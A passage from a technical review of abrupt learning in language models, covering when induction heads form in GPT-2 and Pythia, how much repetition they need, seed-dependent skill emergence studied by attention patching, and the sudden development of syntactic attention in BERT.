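| 16 × 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
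| 16 × 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Lengthening the context helps less as the context grows. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of steps before induction heads formed to a third, and going from 256 to 1,024 halved it. The last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048, reduced it by a factor of only 1.12, where the law gives 1.54. The law's single exponent averages over this change. Larger batches show the same pattern. An eightfold increase from 16 to 128 sequences cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.3, but a further fourfold increase cut it by a factor of only 1.2. The last two measured formation times are less exact than the others, because the researchers saved checkpoints only every 100 million tokens after the first 100 million.

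The law also leaves out the learning rate. All the GPT-2 models had the same peak learning rate, although developers often change it together with the batch size. In the saddle account, the learning rate directly affects the length of the wait, so the law may not hold for runs with a different peak learning rate.

### The predicted date for Pythia

Pythia uses a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, so each step processes about 2.1 million tokens. Under the law, induction heads should form after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues show the measured formation times for the six Pythia models only as points on a graph, so they can't be compared exactly with the prediction. But the prediction falls within the range of 64 million to 2 billion tokens from the earlier study.

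The 35 models used to fit the law include the Pythia models, so the estimate of 390 steps isn't a forecast of unseen runs. The fits to the six repeated settings come closer to a forecast because they include no Pythia models. Their average coefficients give about 330 steps, or 0.7 billion tokens. The two estimates agree fairly well, considering that the largest batch in those six settings was half the size of Pythia's.

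Both numbers fall between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 (0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens), which limits how precisely anyone can test them. The geometry of Pythia's hidden states changes in the same interval, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether either change caused the other.

### How much repetition induction heads need

The law predicts when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on how often copying what followed a token earlier in the text correctly predicts the next token. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence K R T M K R S, the second K and the second R are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second K is followed by R again, but the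 second R is followed by S instead of T, so the reliability is 1/2.

To control both, they generated artificial text. They counted which tokens follow which in the web text, used these counts to sample sequences of 64 tokens, and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models on different combinations and found a fairly clear boundary between those that formed induction heads and those that didn't:

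$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats have to be followed by the same token as before. If half of all tokens are repeats, 20% is enough. The strength of the induction heads depended more than twice as much on this reliability as on the frequency of repeats. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not at a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

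This makes sense for a head that copies, because when reliability is low most of its predictions are wrong, and attending to earlier matches helps little however many there are. If repeats are few but reliable, the head can seldom copy, but its predictions are usually right when it does.

The formula for the boundary overestimates how much repetition induction heads need in ordinary text, at least as measured by averages. In sequences of 64 tokens, the web text that the counts came from has a frequency of about 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07, but the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, the reliability is 0.14, and the formula requires 0.21. Induction heads formed in both cases.

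One likely reason is that in the artificial text, every repeated token is equally likely to be followed by the same token as before. In ordinary text, the first piece of a surname is almost always followed by the same second piece when it recurs, whereas a second "the" is usually followed by a different word. A model can learn to copy from the reliable cases even if the average rate is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible way to imitate language.

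Texts also differ widely in repetition. In the Pile, Pythia's training text, the reliability at 1,024 tokens is about 0.54, well above the boundary. Smaller vocabularies usually increase repetition, because they split more words into several tokens. Olsson and colleagues still saw the sudden change develop the same way when they trained some of their small models on a different dataset.

In their third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the natural token counts with Markov chains of their own design. They varied whether the next token depends on the current one, whether tokens form categories that behave alike, and how unequal the token frequencies are. These choices gave nine kinds of text, each of which they combined with different amounts of repetition:

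- With a frequency and reliability of 0.1, no text produced induction heads.
- With both at 0.9, induction heads formed whenever the next token depended on the current one.
- With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, they formed only if the text also had categories and very unequal token frequencies, as natural language does.

When the next token did not depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with the most repetition. This fits the earlier suggestion that ordinary word sequences help previous-token heads form before any induction head exists to use them. But the result depends on the measure, because heads in some of these models did raise the probability of the right token without attending to it in the usual way. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain how.

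### Repetition and the start of the rise

Aoyama and colleagues tested whether repetition in ordinary text affects when induction heads form. They selected passages of 64 tokens and varied the share that contained at least one repeated pair, keeping batch size and context length fixed. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

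This seems to conflict with the result for associative recall, where repetition shortened the plateau. Part of the conflict comes from how each group measured time. Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy reached 5%, whereas Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the score first began to rise. Suppose two models start improving at step 5,000, one by 0.10 per thousand steps and the other by 0.05. Aoyama and colleagues' method gives both the same emergence point, but a threshold of 0.2 puts the first model at step 7,000 and the second at step 9,000. More repetition in ordinary text would therefore also shorten the wait if researchers measured it with a threshold.

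The evidence against an earlier start is also weak. Across seven models, the rise tended to start earlier with more repetition (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). With so few models, a moderate effect could easily miss statistical significance.

The experiments also differed in what repetition changed. In associative recall, every answer requires the model to look up a pair, and repeating the pair gives the model more correct positions to attend to. In the selected passages, repetition mainly determined how often looking up a pair was useful. An experiment closer to the synthetic one would repeat the same pair several times within a passage while holding constant the number of passages with any repetition. It would also test, in language models, Muşat and colleagues' suggestion that clusters of related items help by making the context effectively shorter.

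### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

The conflict over context length is harder to attribute to measurement. In ordinary text, the rise started earlier and was steeper with longer contexts, so timing it by a threshold would also give an earlier date. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts have opposing effects. They help induction heads form by adding tokens to each step and by containing more repeated pairs, but they also delay formation by making the right token harder to find among the others.

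Associative recall mostly isolates the third effect. Zucchet and colleagues used batches of 32 sequences with one scored answer each, so the model trained on 32 answers per step, however long the sequences were. A language model predicts a token at every position, so with a batch size of 16 it makes about 1,000 predictions per step at a context length of 64 and about 16,000 at 1,024. The mathematical theories leave out the benefit of more predictions per step because they assume that each update uses the average over all possible data.

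A rough calculation suggests how more predictions per step could make induction heads form in fewer steps. When random variation in the gradient is much larger than its average, Adam's progress per step depends on the ratio between the two. Using four times as many independent sequences halves the random variation, so progress should be twice as fast. The number of steps should therefore be inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, which is an exponent of 0.5. The measured exponent is 0.37, and the fits to the repeated settings give 0.47. When random variation no longer dominates, larger batches should help less, as they did above 128 sequences. This would make the saddle account compatible with the effect of batch size.

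More tokens per step can't be the whole explanation, however, because batch size and context length would then have the same exponent. With the number of tokens per step held constant, the law still gives a reduction in formation time by a factor of 1.19 for each doubling of the context, or about 1.09 with the coefficients from the repeated settings. The extra repetition in longer contexts could explain this, although the experiment with selected passages found no significant effect of repetition on when the rise starts. Either that experiment missed a real effect, or longer contexts help in some other way.

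The third effect may also be visible in ordinary text. In another set of runs, with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads formed later again as contexts grew long. Aoyama and colleagues think that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition may run out while the search keeps getting harder. They stress that they have not shown this to be the cause, or that the reversal occurs in other settings. If they are right, the law holds only up to some context length, beyond which language models would behave more like the models trained on associative recall.

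Separating the three effects requires changing one at a time. To make only the search harder, researchers could lengthen 256-token passages to 1,024 tokens with unrelated text that creates no new repeated pairs, and leave the added tokens out of the loss. Each step would then contain the same predictions and useful repeats, spread over a longer context. If the synthetic results apply to language models, induction heads should form later. Researchers could test the effect of repetition by replacing some of the added text with text that repeats pairs from the original passage, and the effect of more predictions per step by including the added tokens in the loss.

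Researchers could also test this in the other direction, by scoring more queries in longer associative recall sequences. If induction heads then formed in fewer steps on longer sequences, that would show that the number of predictions per step is enough to reverse the synthetic result.

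## Single skills that appear suddenly in Pythia models

Induction heads begin to form at about the same step in models of very different sizes. The timing of single skills varies much more, even for skills that rely on copying from earlier in the text. Baherwani and colleagues measured when four such skills appeared in fifty Pythia training runs and tested whether attention was delaying them, as it does on the moving-window sum. No other study applies the attention explanation from synthetic tasks so directly to single skills in language models.

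### Finding the step at which a skill appears

The fifty runs cover five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. One run of each size comes from the original Pythia family, and the other nine come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how the text is shuffled and cut into training sequences, so differences between runs may not come from the initial weights alone.

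Baherwani and colleagues tested each skill with a single prompt:

| Skill | Prompt | Right next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string that ends in 8 9, then the same string without its last token | 9 |
| In-context repetition | Text in which "tion" follows "atten", then "atten" again | tion |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |

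They counted a skill as acquired if the right token was the model's most likely answer at the final checkpoint. They used binary search to find the emergence point, testing a checkpoint in the middle of training, keeping the half in which the answer changed from wrong to right, and repeating this until two neighbouring checkpoints remained. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154.

All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying prompt, while some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size varied widely in when they learned it, but larger models learned it earlier on average. In-context repetition appeared fairly early even in small models. Indirect object identification was harder, and most runs with around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, lacked it.

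### How abrupt the jumps are

In the runs Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. But the plateau on the moving-window sum task lasted only about 100 steps, about a tenth of the 1,000-step interval between Pythia's later checkpoints.

A graph of probability can also show a long flat stretch where the loss has no plateau. If the probability of the right token rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, the curve still looks flat, but the loss on that token has fallen from 10.8 to 4.6 nats.

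The emergence point has a similar weakness because it depends on which token the model ranks first. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the correct token can rise from last to second without any change in accuracy.

These effects can exaggerate a jump, but they can't produce a large one from very slow learning. For a token's probability to rise from 5% to 95% within one 1,000-step interval, its odds against all other tokens have to grow 361-fold. That is fast relative to a run of 143,000 steps, even if nobody can tell how the change unfolded within the interval.

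### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They used attention patching in four steps:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
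3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by the size of the rise.
4. They replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

If $\mathbf v_j$ is the information that a head passes on from position $j$, the patched head's output at position $i$ is

$$\tilde{\mathbf o}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}^{\text{later}}\,\mathbf v_j^{\text{earlier}}$$

so only the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the later checkpoint. Before choosing the top 16, the researchers discarded heads that had increased their attention to the first token from every position. Many trained heads attend to the first token whatever the text, and such heads often ranked highly without showing a pattern related to the task.

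Patching the 16 heads recovered most of the gain in probability. Patching fewer recovered less, so the improvement depended on several heads together. In the copying example, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to more focused attention, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. The same kind of change occurred on the synthetic tasks.

On the indirect object prompt, by contrast, the head that Baherwani and colleagues examined already gave much of its attention from the final position to "John" before the model succeeded. Afterwards, most of this attention went to "Mary". The head's attention had been concentrated on the wrong name, so near-uniform attention can't explain why this head was not yet useful.

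### Limits of the patching evidence

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt and then measured their joint effect on the same prompt, which favours heads that happen to help with that prompt. To check how far the choice carries over, they compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in 410-million-parameter models. On average, about 6 of the 16 were the same, compared with between 1 and 2 expected by chance. In one run, only 2 were the same. The prompts therefore share part of a mechanism, but many of the selected heads may matter for only one prompt.

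A more basic limit is that an attention pattern depends on the hidden states from earlier layers as well as on the head's own weights. Copying a pattern from a later checkpoint therefore also copies the effect of any improvement in those layers. The patterns may have been missing because the head's query and key weights changed slowly during training, or because the hidden states did not yet contain the information the head needed.

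The test also uses a checkpoint from at most 1,000 steps before the model succeeds, when the rest of the circuit may be nearly ready. If attention had delayed the skill for much longer, the same patch should work even in checkpoints from thousands of steps earlier.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps on web text, some of them after a short period of training on synthetic sequences. The sequences came either from a formal language of matching brackets or from neural cellular automata, in which a small network repeatedly updates a grid of cells. Both kinds of synthetic training made in-context repetition appear earlier, even when the synthetic tokens counted towards the total, but they did not consistently help with pattern completion.

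The researchers tested these models every ten steps, which shows when a skill appears much more precisely than the released Pythia checkpoints do. However, they used only four seeds. The result shows that earlier training can make a skill appear sooner, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason, because synthetic training changes the whole network.

### Two tasks with a known attention pattern

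Baherwani and colleagues used two synthetic tasks to study attention under controlled conditions. In the linear-map task, the model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on a fixed set of three input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Given only two of the three, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so finding part of the set doesn't improve the model's prediction.

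A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task through a series of loss plateaus and drops, learning one output bit at each drop. In one case, the loss on a single output fell between steps 2,500 and 3,000, just as two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times, much as different Pythia runs learn the same skill at different steps.

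The difficulty depended on both the number of input bits and how many of them each output used:

| Input bits | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 | The model learned every version |
| 16 | Hardest when each output depended on about half the inputs |
| 32 | Almost no progress in 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on one input or on all of them |

There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. These numbers give a rough idea of how the search grows, although a transformer doesn't try the sets one by one. When an output depends on every input, uniform attention is already correct, which helps explain why this case is easy.

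The researchers then added a constant $c$ to the attention scores of the correct positions before the softmax, which multiplies their weight relative to the other positions by $e^c$. With this change, the plateaus disappeared. On the task with 16 input bits, eight of them relevant to each output, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000. As with Gopalani and Hu's intervention on the moving-window sum, this is strong evidence that attention causes the delay on this task.

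In the cellular-automata task, each sequence contains 16 rows of coloured cells. A cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above, according to one of 256 rules. The model must infer the rule from the earlier rows. The correct attention pattern is simple, but longer rows make the relevant cells harder to find. As rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt and the plateaus became longer. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

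They kept the number of tokens per step the same in these comparisons, so longer rows meant fewer sequences per batch. This sharpens the contrast with induction heads in ordinary text, which form slightly earlier with longer contexts even at a fixed number of tokens per step, according to the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted.

Adding rows had a less regular effect. A small increase from very few rows could shorten the plateau, because the model had more evidence about the rule, but further rows lengthened it again. Longer contexts can therefore speed up or slow down learning on the same synthetic task. Aoyama and colleagues saw a similar reversal in ordinary text with very long contexts.

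More attention heads also lowered the final loss on both tasks. On the linear map, a model with 128 heads of dimension 1 learned quickly, although each head could use only one number per position to compare positions. On the cellular automata, models with such small heads learned more slowly, probably because the heads could store too little information about the rule. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern, so adding heads makes it more likely that at least one does.

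Both tasks use patterns that depend on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content. The researchers caution that content-based patterns may behave differently. The tasks show that a search for the right positions can produce long plateaus, but the effect may not be the same size for copying in natural text.

### Success that depends on the seed

This work was partly meant to explain a result from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, although they differed only in their random seed.

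As network size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Training only one network per size could therefore show either steady or sudden improvement on the same task, which complicates forecasts based on single runs. The split between success and failure remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, so strict scoring alone does not explain it.

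They found a similar split in a language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values in 80 copies. They then trained the copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. All copies of a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher.

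Random timing would explain such splits. If a skill appears suddenly at step $T$ and training stops at step $E$, the share of successful runs is

$$\Pr(T\le E)$$

When larger models tend to acquire a skill earlier, the share of runs that have acquired it by a given point in training grows smoothly with model size, even though each run has either acquired the skill or not. The Pythia results fit this account, because the point at which the skill appears varies between seeds and comes earlier in larger models.

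This explanation is less convincing for the addition task. Zhao and colleagues trained those networks to convergence on the training lengths, so the failed networks had probably learned a method that works up to 35 digits but not beyond. More training of the same kind might never have changed that. In the Qwen experiment, all attention layers except the last kept their trained weights, so learning attention patterns from scratch can't be the whole cause there either. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and that the seed affects which ones it learns.

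Single prompts also make training look more random than averages do. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia runs of the same size had very similar average accuracy on test sets throughout training, apart from two unusual runs. On individual questions, the runs agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. Baherwani and colleagues report that, within one run, the same skill emerges at different steps on different prompts. They speculate that a model may learn how to copy at one point and when to copy on a particular prompt at another. Much of the variation between seeds could therefore be specific to the chosen prompt, and the skill as a whole may vary less.

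### A skill that first gets worse

Binary search finds the first success only if a model that has acquired a skill keeps it. Baherwani and colleagues report that this held in their data. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also saw little forgetting on four simple tasks. The clearest exception was their smallest model (70 million parameters), which got worse late in training at matching verbs to subjects.

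The assumption is less safe on broader tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all model sizes below 410 million parameters, especially the smallest. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden rises in loss and drops in accuracy. Because the search starts from the final checkpoint, a small model that learned a prompt and later lost it would be recorded as never having had the skill. Such cases would make small models look less capable of learning the skill than they are.

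Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a more surprising change in indirect object identification. They compared only the probabilities of the two names, using the difference

$$D=\ln p(\text{Mary})-\ln p(\text{John})$$

and counted an answer as correct if $D$ was above zero. A model that can't tell the names apart gets half the prompts right. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model began near this level, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rose almost to 100%. Over the same period, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.80 at step 5,000.

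The dip also occurred with new names and new sentences, and in nine more runs that differed in the initial weights, the data order or both. The lowest accuracy in those runs averaged 27.7%. In a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. At the low point, some heads already copied the repeated name to the output. When they replaced these heads' output with its average on prompts without a repeated name, $D$ rose by 0.80. They had selected the heads on separate prompts, which avoids the selection problem in the patching experiment. When they changed the name that the heads read at the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

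At step 2,000, the head that later lowers the probability of the repeated name gave only 0.9% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 85% at step 3,000. Uniform attention over a prompt of the example's length would give about 7%. The head's attention was therefore far from uniform before it became useful, so the near-uniform attention that marks a synthetic plateau is again absent.

The researchers then copied the fully trained weights of this one head into the checkpoint at the low point. This recovered 35% of the total improvement in $D$ between the low point and the end of training. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it recovered 68% and 41%. This tests more than attention patching does, because the earlier model has to compute the head's attention from its own hidden states. The result shows that those hidden states already contained enough information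 for the trained head to work fairly well, and that much of what was missing was in the head's weights.

Copying a repeated name gives the wrong answer here, but copying is useful in much other text. Pretraining can therefore strengthen a component that worsens the model's answer to one prompt while the overall loss falls. This can't happen in the same way when a network learns only a synthetic task. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. They suggest that suppressing a name may become useful only after the model has begun to promote it, which would be another case of one part of a circuit depending on another.

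The dip doesn't directly contradict the binary search. At the low point, the model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so it would have failed a test of its top token both before and during the dip. At the end of training, most runs at around this size failed Baherwani and colleagues' top-token test, yet the 160-million-parameter model almost always ranked the right name above the wrong one. Many runs that seem to lack the skill may therefore be able to choose between the names but still give some other word a higher probability.

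### Why larger models succeed earlier

Larger models can acquire skills earlier even if model size doesn't affect when induction heads begin to form. After the heads begin to form, a model still has to learn to give the right token a higher probability than any other token. A larger model may do this sooner because its heads strengthen faster or because its other layers make better use of what the heads copy.

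Some skills also need more than an induction head. Tigges and colleagues found that the heads that copy the correct name in indirect object identification form after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, usually later than induction heads. Small models could match large ones at first and fall behind later in training, when skills like this one develop. To test this, researchers could track prefix-matching scores and the rank of the correct token in the same fifty runs.

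The difference may also be limited to small models. Aoyama and colleagues' smallest model had 50 million parameters, and most of the Pythia models they added were larger than any that Baherwani and colleagues used. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that, beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On a task that involved choosing a later year, all models with at least 160 million parameters learned at about the same rate. On indirect object identification, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly, at closer to the rate of the 160 million parameter model.

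This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that larger models find attention patterns sooner. The number of heads alone doesn't explain the timing either. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 128 heads, while the 410-million-parameter model has 384. If the number of heads alone determined the speed, the larger model should be slower, but Dahiya and Blondin found its low point at step 1,000, one checkpoint earlier than in the smaller model.

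## Grammar learned suddenly, late or only for a time

In BERT, an early Google language model, attention heads come to link grammatically related words within a short stretch of training. The total loss falls steeply at the same time, and grammar test scores rise soon afterwards. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked this change and then altered it during training, which few studies of language models have done. Two studies from June 2026 fit the synthetic picture less well. In one, models succeed first on phrases that occur in their training text, and on other phrases only hundreds of steps later. In the other, a small model learns a rule about pronouns and then loses it.

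### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT is trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. Its attention heads can therefore attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike those in GPT-2 or Pythia.

To measure grammatical structure in attention, Chen and colleagues used dependency parses, which link each word in a sentence to a parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". They took head $h$'s guess at the parent of word $i$ to be the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction:

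$$\text{parent}_h(i)=\arg\max_{j}\;\max\big(\alpha^{(h)}_{ij},\,\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\big)$$

For each type of relation, such as adjective to noun, they kept the head that predicted parents most accurately. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parents these heads find. A head can do well without tracking grammar, because English articles often come right before their nouns and a head that attends to neighbouring words would find many of their parents.

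The researchers measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The researchers dated each change by the point $t$ where a curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

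$$\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped at the start of this fall and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began rising faster later, while the loss was still dropping. The learning rate warmup ended at step 10,000, so it can't explain the change. The jumps also remained when the researchers replaced both accuracies with continuous measures, and when they plotted them against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps.

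This looks more like a synthetic plateau than the induction bump does, because the total loss falls by a large amount well after warmup. But UAS, like the prefix-matching score, can't show whether attention was near uniform beforehand.

BERT's training partly resembled representation collapse. The researchers estimated how many dimensions BERT's summaries of different texts occupied. This number fell steeply just before UAS jumped, then rose until grammatical skill began to improve. They did not report whether hidden states at different positions within a text became parallel, as happens on synthetic tasks.

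### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

To test whether grammatical skill depends on this attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\max_h\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}+\max_h\alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\Big)$$

The sum covers all pairs of words that a dependency links, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between related words, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

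| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden tokens | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further before testing it.

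When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP accuracy jumped clearly. This is good evidence that the sudden gain in grammar depends on this attention or on something closely tied to it. But the model still reached 67% on BLiMP, well above chance, so it learned part of the grammar in another way. Across 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their seeds, higher UAS did not correlate with better grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention may only need to reach some threshold.

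Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss sooner but left the model much worse in the end. On Baherwani and colleagues' synthetic tasks, by contrast, promoting attention to the correct positions helped the model learn. Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so pushing heads towards grammatical relations may limit their use of other helpful context.

Suppressing syntactic attention also revealed an alternative that normally competes with it. The suppressed model's loss began to fall rapidly at about step 6,000, much earlier than in the unaltered model. It improved first at predicting hidden words from long stretches of context, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. Chen and colleagues conclude that it relied more on the general content of a passage than on local grammar. But step 6,000 falls within warmup, so this early drop is weaker evidence of abrupt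 learning than the later one.

When the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than in the unaltered model. The final loss was also lower, but only by 0.02 nats, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and choosing this way favours lucky results. Lifting the penalty around step 6,000, during the alternative transition, produced the worst models. When the penalty lasted even longer, UAS never jumped.

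The saddle account does not obviously explain this last result, because a model that has spent longer near a saddle should still be able to leave it. By then, BERT has moved to a different partial solution, where syntactic attention may help too little for the model to develop it.

### Batch size and the later effects

When this change happens depends on batch size as well as on the amount of text. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox adapted UAS to models that attend only to earlier tokens. They trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and also measured three Pythia models. In a two-layer GPT-2 model trained with four sequences per batch, UAS rose abruptly between 16 million and 64 million tokens. In Pythia, which was trained with far larger batches, it rose at about 512 million tokens.

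The order reverses when training is measured in steps. The GPT-2 model, trained on 4,096 tokens per step, took about 4,000 to 16,000 steps, whereas Pythia took about 250. The models also differ in size and training text, so batch size may not explain the whole gap. But induction heads follow the same pattern, forming after fewer steps but more tokens when batches are larger. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether their law for induction heads also holds for syntactic attention.

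BLiMP accuracy in Pythia began to rise suddenly right after UAS did. In GPT-2, accuracy had already been rising since about 4 million tokens. It paused between 32 million and 64 million, and then rose again. Some grammatical contrasts must therefore be learnable without syntactic attention, for instance from common word sequences, and this attention adds to a skill that is already improving.

The amount of distinct text also matters. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) describes small BERT models trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 sequences. Syntactic attention emerged abruptly only when the set was large enough, and the required size was about the same for the most common grammatical relations. Because the sequences were repeated many times, this result resembles grokking more than a plateau on fresh data.

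Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how people read. People tend to spend longer on words to which a language model gives a low probability, so a model's probabilities help to predict reading times. In three of four datasets, these predictions were best around the time specialised heads formed, then got worse even though the model kept improving at predicting text. This decline didn't occur in a GPT-2 model without attention layers, but it did occur in a one-layer model, even though that model can't form induction heads.

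When Aoyama and Wilcox penalised syntactic attention in two-layer GPT-2 models, UAS stayed very low and BLiMP accuracy fell, which repeats the main result from BERT in a different kind of model. The fit to reading times also declined less with the penalty, though it still declined. Removing single heads from trained models gave no consistent result, so they suggest that the fit declines more because the transition changes what the model learns next than because of the new heads themselves. They call the evidence on the cause somewhat inconclusive.

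### Familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones

Grokking involves a long delay between success on training examples and success on new ones, but pretraining has no training examples of a grammar test. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* instead divides BLiMP pairs into exposed and unexposed. For each pair, the researchers extracted the shortest phrase that contains both the contrast and the word that determines which version is correct, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version occurred word for word in the text that the model saw during the experiment, and as unexposed otherwise.

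They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and the first with 80% on unexposed pairs. In the 60-million-parameter model, it varied with the seed and the type of grammar:

| Grammatical contrast | Example | Lag in steps |
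|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | (same type of agreement) | 0 |
| Subject and verb, verb changes | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, noun changes | students perform / student perform | 300–900 |
| Irregular past forms | The mushroom went / The mushroom gone | 500–600 |
| Sentences with "there" | There is soon to / There is willing to | 400–500 |

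To check whether the lags arose by chance, the researchers randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. For every contrast except the second determiner set, the real lag was longer than chance would explain in at least two seeds.

The random groups rule out group size as the explanation, but not word frequency. Phrases in the training text are likely to contain common words, and a model may learn the number and grammar of common words first. The exposed pairs would then be easier even if the model had never seen those exact phrases. The classification also covers all 2,000 steps, so the model may have answered some exposed pairs correctly before it saw their phrases. A better comparison would match the words for frequency and count only phrases the model had already seen.

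The delay also differs from classical grokking, because both groups improve over the same few hundred steps while the model's training loss is still falling rapidly, from 7.59 nats at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000. A rule that spreads gradually from common words to rarer ones would produce the same lag.

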